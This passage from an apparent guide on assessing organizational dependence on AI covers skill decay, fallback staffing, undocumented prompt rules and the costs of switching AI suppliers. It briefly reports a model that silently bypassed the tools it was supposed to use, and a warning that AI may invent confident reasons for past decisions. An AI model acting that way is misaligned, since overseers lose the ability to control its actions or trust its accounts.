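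The effect therefore seems to depend on how much of the thinking the AI does, and an assessor can't predict it from the amount of use or infer it from people's work with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. They did worse alone afterwards than their performance with AI suggested. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. In the claims office, a new handler who settles 25 claims a day with the assistant could be learning the job quickly or hardly at all.

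### Choosing which skills to test

Losing a skill is a warning sign only if the organization still needs it. For each step in its register, the claims office can ask whether handlers would have to do that step if the AI were gone, and whether they need to understand it to catch the AI's mistakes. If neither is true, the skill is obsolete. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars no longer need to do. Maintaining such a skill would take time that staff could spend learning something useful.

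A skill still matters if its replacement could fail together with the AI. For example, handlers have stopped deciphering photographed forms because the scanner does that, but they would have to do it again if the scanner failed along with the assistant. The Finnish accountants' knowledge of depreciation looked obsolete as long as they had the software.

An organization may also need a skill for legal reasons. The Finnish accountants remained responsible for the tax reports they submitted, even when they could not explain them.

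### Setting the tests

The best time for the first test is before the AI is deployed, so that each person's later results can be compared with their first. An organization that did not test then can use old work records, though these rarely show how hard each case was or who helped with it.

Nobody knows how often to repeat the tests, because research on how fast office skills fade is scarce. The possible loss in Poland appeared within about three months, while the one in Finland remained hidden for years. A reasonable plan is to test every three months after deployment, then once a year if the results are stable. The office should also test again whenever the AI takes over another step.

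Suppose each handler in the claims office spends one day a quarter on a test without AI. At 4.6 claims a day, each claim takes about 98 minutes, so four claims fill six and a half hours of a 7.5-hour day. The handler spends the remaining hour checking settlements that someone else has prepared.

| Part of the test | Per handler | Whole office, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent claims, settled from start to finish | 3 | 36 |
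| Rare or difficult claims | 1 | 12 |
| Finished settlements to check for errors | 6 | 72 |

Each quarter, the test takes 12 days of handlers' time, enough to process about 300 claims at the usual pace with AI, or one day's output for the office. The office can spread the tests over several weeks to limit the effect on any one day's output.

The random claims show how handlers cope with ordinary work. They will probably leave out unusual cases, such as a fire for which two insurers share the cost. If one claim in a hundred is unusual in this way, a random sample of 36 has only a 30% chance of containing one. Handlers may lose the skills needed for rare claims first, because they practise them least. The office should add rare claims deliberately and report the results separately, since including them in the average would make ordinary work look worse than it is.

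The third part tests fault-finding, the skill with the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial. On average, two of the six settlements contain an error, but the number varies so that handlers can't guess when to stop looking. The best errors to use are ones the assistant has actually made. Handlers have to explain each error, and they lose points for objecting to a correct settlement. Unlike in the previous section's bad-advice test, handlers know there may be errors, so this part shows whether they can find them when they try.

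One round contains about 24 errors. If handlers catch 80% of them, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. With a year's results, it shrinks to about 8. Each person would see only about eight errors in a year, too few to judge them individually. Budzyń and colleagues had the same problem and warn against drawing conclusions about individual doctors. The office should use the results to judge the group, and tell the handlers so, because people who fear for their jobs may look for ways to cheat.

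Regular tests also give staff practice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI off to maintain unaided skills, and auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Handlers who take the tests may retain their skills better than those who don't, so everyone should take a turn.

### Making the comparisons fair

Handlers' scores can fall simply because the claims have become harder. Suppose that before the AI arrived, 80% of the claims were simple and 20% were complex, and handlers correctly settled 95% of the simple ones and 80% of the complex ones. Their overall score was 92%. If half of the claims are now complex and handlers are exactly as good as before at each type, the overall score falls to 87.5%. To remove the effect of the new mix, the office applies today's score for each type to the old proportions:

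adjusted score = (0.8 × score on simple claims) + (0.2 × score on complex claims)

This gives 92% again, so handlers have lost no skill. The adjustment works only for differences the office has recorded. This limited the Polish study, where the reasons for many colonoscopies were missing.

Changes in who does the work can mislead in the same way. Among the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% before the AI to 36.3% after its removal. This is weak evidence of a lasting gain in skill, because three of the doctors with below-average rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first. If each doctor had kept the same share of the work, the later rate would have been about 30%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for who did each procedure, also shows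 almost no change.

The claims office should calculate one score for handlers who took both the earlier and the later test, and another for all current handlers. If the office replaces two retiring veterans with people who have never settled a claim alone, the first score may stay the same while the second drops. To see whether new handlers are failing to learn, the office can compare them with earlier recruits. If recruits with a year's experience used to settle four claims a day by hand and now settle two, they are missing something that their predecessors learned.

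Staff who don't use the AI help to separate its effect from everything else that changed. Suppose the office's handlers went from 5 claims a day to 4.6, while handlers at a branch without the AI went from 5 to 4.8 over the same period. Something that affected both groups, such as longer policy documents, probably accounts for 0.2 of the fall, which leaves 0.2 that may be due to the AI. A branch that doesn't have the AI yet is a better comparison than individuals who refuse to use it, because those who refuse may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Comparison with a similar Polish clinic without AI would have shown how much the end of screening mattered.

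How much a loss of skill matters depends on how close the service is to its minimum. With 12 handlers, the claims office would settle only 60 claims a day by hand even if everyone returned to the old rate of 5, so retraining could not bring it near its minimum of 150. The second office has 33 handlers and needs 4.55 claims a day from each to meet the minimum, so a drop from 4.6 to 4.5 would leave it short. Most tests would not detect a decline that small, so this office should test more often and treat 4.55 as its warning level.

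### Why confidence surveys and override rates are weak substitutes

Asking staff whether they could still do the work takes less effort than testing them, but it is less reliable because people can't report forgetting a step they no longer know exists. A survey at the Finnish firm before 2015 would probably have found no cause for concern, since one accountant later said she had had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the software. Surveys can also overstate the loss of skill, because an experienced handler who feels rusty may do well after an hour's practice. They are most useful for choosing which tasks to test first, such as those many people feel unsure about.

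Another tempting measure is the override rate, the share of the AI's proposals that staff change or reject. Many systems could record it automatically, and a falling rate might seem to show that staff have stopped thinking for themselves. But the rate depends on the AI as well as the staff:

override rate = (e × d) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, d is the share of wrong proposals that staff catch, and f is the share of correct proposals that they change by mistake.

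| Situation | e | d | f | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% |
| The AI improves | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% |
| Staff get worse at catching errors | 10% | 33% | 2% | 5.1% |

The override rate falls to the same level in both later situations, although staff are as good as ever in one and miss two thirds of the errors in the other. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI is poor or that staff are rejecting good proposals. At the Finnish firm, the software was right and the accountants had stopped checking it, so the override rate would have been close to zero whether or not they could do the work.

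The office can estimate d from the planted errors in its skill test, or by having reviewers recheck a random sample of the proposals that handlers accepted and rejected. But d measures only how well handlers check a settlement proposed to them. A handler who catches most of the assistant's mistakes may still be unable to work out a settlement from an unread file, and only the claims that handlers settle from start to finish test that ability.

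## Checking written procedures and fallback staff

Twelve claims handlers could pass every skill test and still be unable to keep the service going without the assistant. They may not know a rule that exists only in the assistant's instructions, and the tests would miss this gap because they use claims the office already knows how to settle. Twelve people are also too few however well they work, which the tests don't show because they measure each person's ability. The assessor has to check separately whether anyone could find out how to do the work and whether there are enough people.

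### Five checks on the manual

Frimpong distinguishes the loss of competent people from the loss of usable procedures. An evaluator can detect the second by checking whether the workflow requires the AI's output and by comparing the procedures from before and after the AI was introduced. Frimpong has not tested this in an organization, but the comparison takes little effort and an office can make it while the AI is still running. If the claims manual now begins with "review the proposed settlement", staff cannot follow it on a day when the AI produces no proposals. They also cannot pay claims without the assistant if the payment software rejects any claim that lacks a severity score and only the assistant produces the score.

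| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| When did someone last carry out the manual procedure? | The date and the finished claims | Nobody has done so since the AI arrived |
| Can someone outside the team complete a claim from the document? | A trial on claims with an agreed answer | The person gets stuck, or finishes with the wrong answer |
| How many rules exist only in prompts, model settings or agent memory? | A list of the AI's rules, matched against the manual | A rule affects payments and no handler can state it |
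| Can a reviewer reconstruct past decisions? | The records for a random sample | The reviewer finds the result but not the reason |
| How many people can explain the system? | Separate explanations from named people | Fewer than two |

The first check needs evidence of recent use, not just a recent date on the cover, since someone may revise a manual every year without anyone using it. Handlers settled 22 claims by hand during the three-hour outage, which counts as a recent use of the method. The assessor should still ask whether they opened the manual or worked from memory.

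For the second, the office could give the manual and five old household claims to someone from motor insurance. An observer notes every question and answers only when the person can't continue. Each question points to a gap in the manual. The observer also has to check the final answers, because the manual may omit a step that everyone has forgotten, as the Finnish accountants forgot about allocating depreciation differences. The outsider would then get a wrong answer without having any trouble following the manual.

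### Rules that exist only in prompts and agents

An AI agent usually works from a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and from tool definitions, which describe the actions it can take, such as issuing a payment. According to *AgenTest* (2026), a paper on finding business errors in such agents, often no separate document sets out what the business requires. Some rules are in the prompt and tool definitions, and others may not be written anywhere. *AgenTest* extracts the written rules and uses a language model to suggest what else a business of that kind would expect. An assessor could build a list the same way, then ask handlers which of the suggested rules are real.

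Suppose the claims office finds 60 rules in the assistant's prompt, settings and saved notes. The manual contains 42 of them and handlers can state another 11, which leaves 7 that nobody in the office knows. One of the 7 might concern the wording of greetings and another might decide when a water damage claim needs a surveyor, so the office should also check how many of last quarter's claims each rule affected. It should look for conflicts between the manual and the assistant's rules as well. If the manual requires a survey above $3,000 and somebody raised the figure in the prompt to $5,000, handlers working by hand would order surveys the office no longer wants.

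Research on coding agents gives some idea of what these instructions look like. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 open-source projects. Developers kept the files up to date, unlike much ordinary documentation, but the files were generally long and hard to read. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) found that nearly all such files state at least one rule, while only a minority preserve shared knowledge and the reasons for it. Someone taking over from the agent would learn how to handle ordinary cases but get little help with unusual ones. Neither study covered offices like the claims office, whose prompts may be better or worse.

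Using agents can also lead an organization to write more down. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI whose coding agent, Codex, could use only what was in the project's own files, so the team moved decisions there from chat threads and people's memories. A single large instruction file soon filled up with stale rules, and the team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and decision logs. Automated checks look for documents that are out of date or badly linked. People can read these files too, but the team organized the project primarily so that Codex could understand it, and Lopopolo does not report whether an engineer could work from the documents without Codex.

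An office that keeps its prompts and its agent's saved notes only in the supplier's account could lose the rules they contain on the same day as the model. Regularly exporting them to plain text prevents this. Rules the model learned by training on past settlements can't be exported because they aren't stored as text, so the office would have to infer them from the decisions.

### Reconstructing past decisions

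Handlers working without the AI would need records of past settlements to guide them on difficult claims and to answer complaints about old settlements. To check that these records exist, a reviewer picks 20 settlements at random from the past year and looks for the original file, the assistant's proposal, the versions of the model and prompt, any change the handler made, and the reason. If the reviewer finds all of these records for all 20, the share of settlements with missing records is probably below 14%.

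Frimpong recommends that organizations save similar records when they withdraw a system, including model outputs, decision logs and data snapshots. An office can't collect these after its supplier suddenly disappears, so it has to save them while the system is in use.

Running an old claim through the assistant again is a poor substitute because, as Shelby points out, an AI system may give different outputs for identical inputs. Asking the model to explain an old decision is no safer. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, on how software teams lose their understanding of what they build. One of these sources warns that AI may make up a confident-sounding reason, which is worse than admitting that it doesn't know.

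### Whether anyone understands AI-written software

Software that a team wrote with AI keeps running when the AI is unavailable, but it will eventually need repair. Suppose the claims office has an AI-written program that calculates payments and needs repair about ten times a year, at random times. The chance that it needs repair while AI is unavailable is about 18% for a five-day outage and about 92% for a three-month one. If people can't make the repair without AI, settling claims depends on AI even though the program doesn't use AI to calculate payments.

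*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code they have just produced with a model. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat, and for a third task read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them.

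| Code | Errors found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants needed 22% less time per error in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with AI, after adjustment for experience and other differences. The interval runs from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be very small. Participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

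The weaker understanding did little harm here. The AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only an extra half minute looking for errors. But each task involved a single method (a short, self-contained piece of a program), and participants looked for errors soon after programming. They said they had found 59% of the errors in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for AI code. Such memories fade, so the half-minute gap might narrow after a year. It might also widen in a large system, where understanding how the parts fit together matters more than remembering a line.

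Unfamiliar code may be the more relevant comparison for an organization, because most maintainers work on programs that a colleague wrote, perhaps years ago. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system, only that the team has enough shared understanding to change it safely. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomized trial in which developers modified other people's code by hand, found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was easier or harder to work on. The trial used early assistants, which left more of the writing to people than current agents do, so it is weak reassurance about a program that agents wrote almost entirely.

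Sending repairs back to the AI is a sign of dependence. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found teams that knowingly accepted working code before anyone could explain it. When a bug appeared, some developers had the agent diagnose and fix it, then relied on tests to confirm the result. Tavantzis and colleagues found practitioners describing similar problems, such as knowledge concentrated in a few people and engineers avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust. One wrote that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. These accounts come from people who chose to write about the problem, and the researchers did not try to estimate how common it is.

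### Two large AI-written programs

In May 2026, one engineer used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the 535,496 lines of Zig over 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

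Sumner argues that the team can maintain the new code because it follows the old code closely, so anyone who understands one understands the other. This is plausible, but that understanding comes from the years people spent on the old version. It will help less as those people leave and as the team reworks the new code into more natural Rust. Sumner does not report a trial in which the team repaired the new code without AI.

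In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, raises a different objection, asking why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to approve a million lines of unreviewed new code. Sumner says that AI reviewers checked every line and that he read much of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. In one, the translation left a temporary value in place of a size limit, an error that affected large projects. Passing tests are therefore poor evidence that people understand a program, although 19 regressions is few for a change of this size.

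The OpenAI team's product is a harder case because it had no earlier human-written version. Codex wrote about a million lines of code in five months, and human review was optional. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know whether the structure of such a system will stay coherent over the years.

An assessor can test maintainers by picking the files that change most often, checking which of them AI wrote, and asking whether two engineers can explain each of those. A practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommends doing this every quarter. The engineers should answer separately and without AI. A better test is to put a bug from last year back into a copy of the program and time two engineers who did not work on the original fix. If the organization can tolerate one day without its payment program and the engineers need three days to fix the bug, the test has revealed a dependence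 that a list of AI tools would have missed.

### Counting the people

The basic calculation for staff is short:

fallback capacity = people available × claims each can settle in a day without the AI

The claims office, as before, has 12 handlers and needs 33.

A count of available staff should allow for absences. The second claims office can settle 152 claims a day only if all 33 handlers come to work. If a tenth of them are on leave or sick, it settles about 137 and misses its minimum. To have 33 handlers at work with that rate of absence, it would need 37 on the payroll.

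Most continuity plans also count people from outside the team. In the table below, the second column shows who is listed in the claims office's plan, and the third shows how many of them confirm they could start within five working days.

| Group | In the plan | Confirmed | Claims a day each | Confirmed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current handlers | 12 | 12 | 4.6 | 55 |
| Former handlers in other departments | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 10 or 11 |
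| Handlers at a branch without AI | 20 | 5 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Agency staff | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If everyone in the plan came, the office would settle about 192 claims a day and pass easily. The confirmed people can settle about 98. Most of the difference comes from the branch, which has its own claims to settle and can't send all its handlers.

Agency staff may be unavailable even if the agency has confirmed them. When a supplier withdraws a model, all its customers lose it at once, and some will call the same agencies. The assessor should ask whether the agency has reserved people for this office or has made the same promise to others.

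An office can also have enough handlers in total but too few with a particular skill. Frimpong's list of evidence includes a staffing capability matrix, a table of who can do which task. If only two of the 12 handlers can settle a fire claim that two insurers share, and one is on holiday, only one person can do that work. Supervisors belong in the matrix too, since 33 handlers will be held up if one supervisor has to approve every payment.

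### Estimating recovery time from hiring and training

When an organization lacks fallback staff, R depends on how quickly it can find and train them. Suppose the claims office needs ten weeks to get approval, advertise, choose 21 recruits and wait for them to leave their old jobs. Each recruit then settles 1 claim a day in the first month, 2 in the second, 3.5 in the third and 4.6 after that.

| Time since losing the AI | Recruits' output | Whole office |
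|---|---|---|
| First 10 weeks | 0 | 55 |
| First month of work | 21 | 76 |
| Second month | 42 | 97 |
| Third month | 73 or 74 | 129 |
| Fourth month | 97 | 152 |

The office would take about 23 weeks to get back to 150 claims a day after losing the AI, compared with a T of one week. Hiring 28 people would cut this to about 19 weeks, but no number of recruits would bring it below ten weeks. Actual recovery would take longer, because the estimate ignores the time experienced handlers spend teaching. A 23-week recovery might be acceptable for a service that could wait six months, such as an archive project.

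The best source for these figures is the organization's own record of its last few vacancies. Published figures are scarce. Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* says that senior posts in software development, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill. Gartner sells advice on such problems and the page gives no supporting data, so the figure is useful mainly as a warning that specialist posts can take much longer to fill than claims handler posts.

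Gartner also predicts that by 2028, AI will train and coach 40% of employees who enter new roles. Whether or not that happens, an assessor should ask who would teach the recruits. If the office's training course runs on the same model as the assistant, recruits may never reach the third month in the table.

### Slower signs

Some decisions weaken the fallback long before they affect output, and they usually leave a record in personnel files, contracts or software licences.

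| Sign | What to record | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Closed junior posts | Trainees hired each year | Fewer experienced people in later years |
| Ended contracts with outside staff | End date, and notice needed to restart | The fastest source of extra people is gone |
| Retired older software | Whether it still starts and accepts current files | Manual work gets slower, or some steps become impossible |
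| No training in the manual method | Date of the last course, and who could teach it | Recruits take longer to become useful |

All of these signs can have causes unrelated to AI, such as falling demand or a cheaper contract elsewhere. Rohde cites Salesforce, which said it needed to recruit fewer engineers and support staff because of AI, but cautions that such statements do not prove AI is replacing workers one for one. The assessor should therefore use these signs to update the capacity calculation rather than count them as proof.

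For example, all 12 handlers in the claims office settled claims by hand before the AI arrived. If two of them leave each year and their replacements can settle only 2 claims a day without it, the office's fallback capacity drops from 55 claims a day to about 40 in three years. After six years, none of the original handlers are left. A headcount would miss this decline because the office still has 12 handlers.

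### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut back on people in customer service and then recruited again. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person, starting with a small trial of remote workers.

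Klarna's assistant kept working, and the company found that it still needed people as well. This is closer to evidence against dependence on AI, although people sometimes cite it as proof that Klarna had become dependent. The figure of 700 was an estimate of workload, not a count of dismissals, and Klarna had been shrinking largely by not replacing staff who left. It is also unclear from the statements how many chats the remaining agents could have handled alone, or how quickly the company could have hired in an emergency.

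The case is more useful as a lesson about M. A company that counts only closed chats can conclude that it no longer needs its agents, then change its mind when it looks at quality, after some of them have left. Setting a quality standard before letting agents go is safer.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues that a fallback an organization has documented but not resourced "is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby argues that it protects the service only if the firm has enough people for the manual path, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise it often enough. Otherwise, Shelby considers the fallback "fictional" and says the firm should classify the AI component as irreducible, regardless of how its register lists it. Frimpong calls the same gap between having the documents and being able to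 act on them "paper compliance".

Reading the plan will not expose such a fallback, because a fictional plan can be as well written as a real one. An auditor can do it in a day or two:

1. Ask for the names behind every phrase like "staff will process claims manually".
2. Call a sample of those people, and ask when they could start and when they last settled a claim by hand.
3. Check whether the same names appear in another service's plan.
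4. Have one of them log in with the AI turned off and complete a claim. Expired passwords and missing permissions tend to turn up here.
5. Ask for the results of the last exercise, including claims settled and errors. A list of who attended is not enough.
6. Find the budget that pays for the practice time and the spare staff.

The plan may also be unavailable. If people can find it only through a search tool that runs on the same model, they need a printed copy.

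At the claims office, the first two steps would be enough. The plan's figure is 192 claims a day, but the calls support only 98, so the manager should change the figure to 98 and record that recovery by hiring would take about 23 weeks. Shelby would have the firm treat a finding like this as one of its most serious.

Managers have a reason not to look for gaps, since whoever finds one may be blamed for it. Frimpong expects few organizations to document such weaknesses voluntarily and thinks buyers or regulators will have to require it. Frimpong also notes that people in aviation report incidents partly because the rules protect them from some of the consequences. Without such rules, an auditor can at least get senior management to agree beforehand that a manager who reports a fallback that exists only on paper will get the money to fix it.

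## Measuring what it would take to change supplier

The claims office would need about 23 weeks to recover by hiring. If its supplier withdrew, it could stay within its limit of five working days only by bringing in another model, and its register still lists the time needed for that as unknown. For a change of supplier, the assessor needs both the recovery time, to judge dependence, and the switching cost, to judge vendor lock-in. A change can be cheap but slow if it needs little work but a month of approvals, or expensive but quick if the organization has paid for most of it in advance.

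### The parts of a switching cost

A single large figure is hard to check, so the assessor should estimate each part separately. The amounts below for the claims office are invented.

| Part | How to estimate it | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and output formats | Adapt one prompt for a second model, time the work, and multiply by the number of prompts | $40,000 |
| Reconnecting tools | Count the programs the assistant reads from or writes to, and get a quote for each | $70,000 |
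| Re-evaluation | Price the time of reviewers, lawyers and security staff | $80,000 |
| Data and fine-tuned models that the office can't take with it | Price rebuilding them elsewhere | $90,000 |
| Retraining staff | Multiply training hours by pay | $20,000 |
| Contract | Add termination fees, minimum payments and any weeks of paying two suppliers | $50,000 |
| Lower quality during the move | Estimate the extra errors and delays, and price the work of fixing them | $50,000 |
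| Total | | $400,000 |

The figure for lower quality assumes that the office settles 270 claims a day instead of 300 for its first 20 days with the new model. Settling the remaining 600 claims by hand, at 98 minutes each, takes 980 hours, or $49,000 of overtime at $50 an hour.

The code that calls the model may need little work. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved public projects off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Projects that only sent prompts to a model added a median of 6 lines of code. The median was 63 for agents that use tools, 155 for systems that search a store of documents, and 693 for projects with a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the customer's own examples). These figures probably understate the work of changing supplier, because only 8% of the projects that named their new model switched to a different supplier.

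Verint, which sells software for customer contact centres, did consider other suppliers. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability ruled out many models before testing began. Two of the remaining models failed because they could not reliably produce answers in the format Verint's software reads. A third had the same fault until engineers added examples to its prompt.

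*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on an agent that extracts data from technical documents. Its developers ran it on three families of models through a single gateway and found six faults. Two produced no error message, and in one of these a model bypassed the tools it was supposed to use. A successful test call to the new model is therefore poor evidence that the whole system works.

Average scores can also hide faults. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Upgrades that raised the average score by as much as 7.3 percentage points also made the models reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. At the claims office, a change on that scale would mean worse proposals on up to 25 of its 300 daily claims. Most of those could be fire claims, so before switching, the office should compare the old and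 new models on each type of claim and run each test claim several times.

What the office has built up inside the supplier's service is the hardest part of a switch to estimate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and the personalization based on it among the things that are hard to move between providers. An agent's memory, meaning its saved notes on past work, is also hard to move. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), moving an agent to another framework requires developers to rewrite its memory logic or translate its files and prompts. A fine-tuned model usually stays with the supplier. The office can train a new one if it has kept the training examples, so the assessor should ask where they are.

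### How much more the supplier could charge

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey the economics of switching costs. A supplier can charge somewhat more than its rivals when its customers would incur costs to leave. But suppliers foresee that profit and compete for new customers with low opening prices, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargains-then-ripoffs". A customer whose initial bargain was large enough may not lose overall. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the opposite extreme for AI models, where nothing makes switching difficult and providers would cut prices until none of them gained anything from serving clients.

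The assessor can estimate how far a supplier could raise its price before leaving would pay:

extra charge per year = (one-off cost of moving ÷ years in the horizon) − (current annual bill − rival's annual bill)

The claims office pays its supplier $600,000 a year and would spend $400,000 to switch. It plans two years ahead, and a rival would do equally good work at the current price. The supplier could therefore raise its price by about $200,000 a year, or 33%, before the office would save money by leaving.

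This result is based on the assumptions that the office's use stays constant, that a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar now, that the rival doesn't help pay for the move, and that the office won't have to move again within two years. The result is sensitive to several of them.

| Assumption | Extra charge per year | Share of current bill |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $200,000 | 33% |
| The office plans one year ahead | $400,000 | 67% |
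| The office plans four years ahead | $100,000 | 17% |
| The rival charges $480,000 a year | $80,000 | 13% |
| The rival pays $150,000 of the moving cost | $125,000 | 21% |
| The office discounts later costs by 10% a year | About $230,000 | 38% |

The time horizon matters most, and it is hard to choose for AI systems. Verint has had to replace models about every 12 months. If the office's supplier retires its model next year, the office will pay for some rewriting and re-evaluation even if it stays. It should subtract that amount from the $400,000, because only the additional cost of leaving ties it to the supplier.

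The extra charge is an upper limit, and the actual increase may be smaller. The supplier may not know the office's costs, a contract may fix the price, and a reputation for sudden increases would put off new customers. Some customers leave when the saving is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper DeepSeek.

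Low switching does not by itself prove lock-in. The same paper reports that closed models processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in mid-2025, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that achieved roughly 90% of their performance. The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so many buyers may have thought the last 10% of performance was worth the money. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That figure compares different models, so it doesn't show how customers respond when their own supplier raises its price.

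OpenRouter's customers also differ from the claims office. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as application developers who want the option to switch suppliers, and predicts that companies with validated systems will switch more slowly.

### Fifteen days against five

To estimate R, the office puts the same tasks in order and counts the working days they would take. The second column shows the count if the office starts from nothing. The third shows the count if it already has a contract with a second supplier, has connected that supplier's model to its own software, and ran a batch of claims through it last month.

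| Step | No preparation | Tested standby |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the loss and decide to move | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vet the new supplier and sign a contract | 4 | 0 |
| Adapt prompts and connections | 5 | 0.5 |
| Re-evaluate on test claims | 3 | 1 |
| Brief handlers and restart | 2 | 1 |
| Total working days | 15 | 3 |

Fifteen days is three times the office's T. By then the office would be 3,675 claims behind normal, which would take about 85 working days to clear at the pace of its last recovery. With the standby, it would be back above its minimum after three days and would not depend on its main supplier.

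The standby has to cover the scanner too. If the scanner's vendor needs a month to change models, R is a month. The standby needs to support only 150 claims a day, half the normal output, so a weaker or cheaper model than the assistant's may be enough.

Setting up the standby means paying $190,000 in advance for the prompts, the connections and the re-evaluation. This reduces the remaining cost of leaving to $210,000, and the most the supplier could add to its price falls from $200,000 to $105,000 a year. Over two years, the office saves at most the $190,000 it spent, and only if the supplier would otherwise have raised its price to the limit. The standby also costs money to keep up to date, so the better reason to buy it is that it cuts R from 15 days to 3.

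### What executives expect and what happens when they try

Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* reports on a survey of 500 executives at large US companies. 89% said they could change AI vendor within four weeks, including 54% who said within five business days. Two thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of these, 42% described a smooth transition, while the other 58% said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected.

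The 58% figure combines failed moves with moves that succeeded after extra work, so it doesn't show how many companies were unable to switch. It also doesn't show how long the moves took, so an assessor can't compare it with the four-week estimates. Zapier, which sells software that connects companies to several AI vendors, benefits if readers conclude that switching without such a product is hard.

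The results of the IBM survey described earlier are gloomier. IDM reports that 71% of the 1,000 executives surveyed said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 81% said a seven-day vendor outage would cause severe or critical disruption. This doesn't contradict Zapier's 89%, because a company can expect a move to be difficult and still finish it in a month. IBM also has a commercial interest. Neither survey measured a recovery time, so an assessor should not base an R in the register on an executive's estimate.

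In Kim's study of real projects, an estimated 82% of moves away from a retired model came after the supplier had shut it down. Only 9% of those late moves came within a week of the shutdown, and 27% within a month. If the claims office were that slow, it would almost certainly miss its limit.

However, the 82% overstates the harm. Reviewers who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a working product. Most of the others were tidying up or planned changes with no reported fault. The projects were public, and some may have had few or no users, so their developers would have had less reason to hurry than a company whose customers complain within minutes.

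Kim found that some common signs of readiness were not associated with moving in time. Among projects that already used an abstraction layer (software that lets a program call different models in the same way), 70% of changes were late, compared with 72% among projects without one. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were just as likely to be late the next time, and popular projects did no better than obscure ones.

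The length of notice mattered more. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. However, the OpenAI change required developers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan. The claims office could complete its 15-day move within even the shortest of these notice periods if somebody reads the notice, so the assessor should check who receives it. Kim found that some projects learned of a retirement only when their requests failed, and notes that a warning email may go to a contractor who set up the account.

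Testing before a move shows what needs fixing. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a company whose search product ran on a series of OpenAI models. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring the first model and three months' notice before retiring the second. Tursio's old prompts passed 97 to 98% of its tests on the newer models, and rewriting them for GPT-4.1 restored the pass rate to 100%. The company also built a set of 110 test questions, based on its customers' real use, to prepare for future moves. Tursio stayed with OpenAI throughout, so its results are weak evidence about changing supplier.

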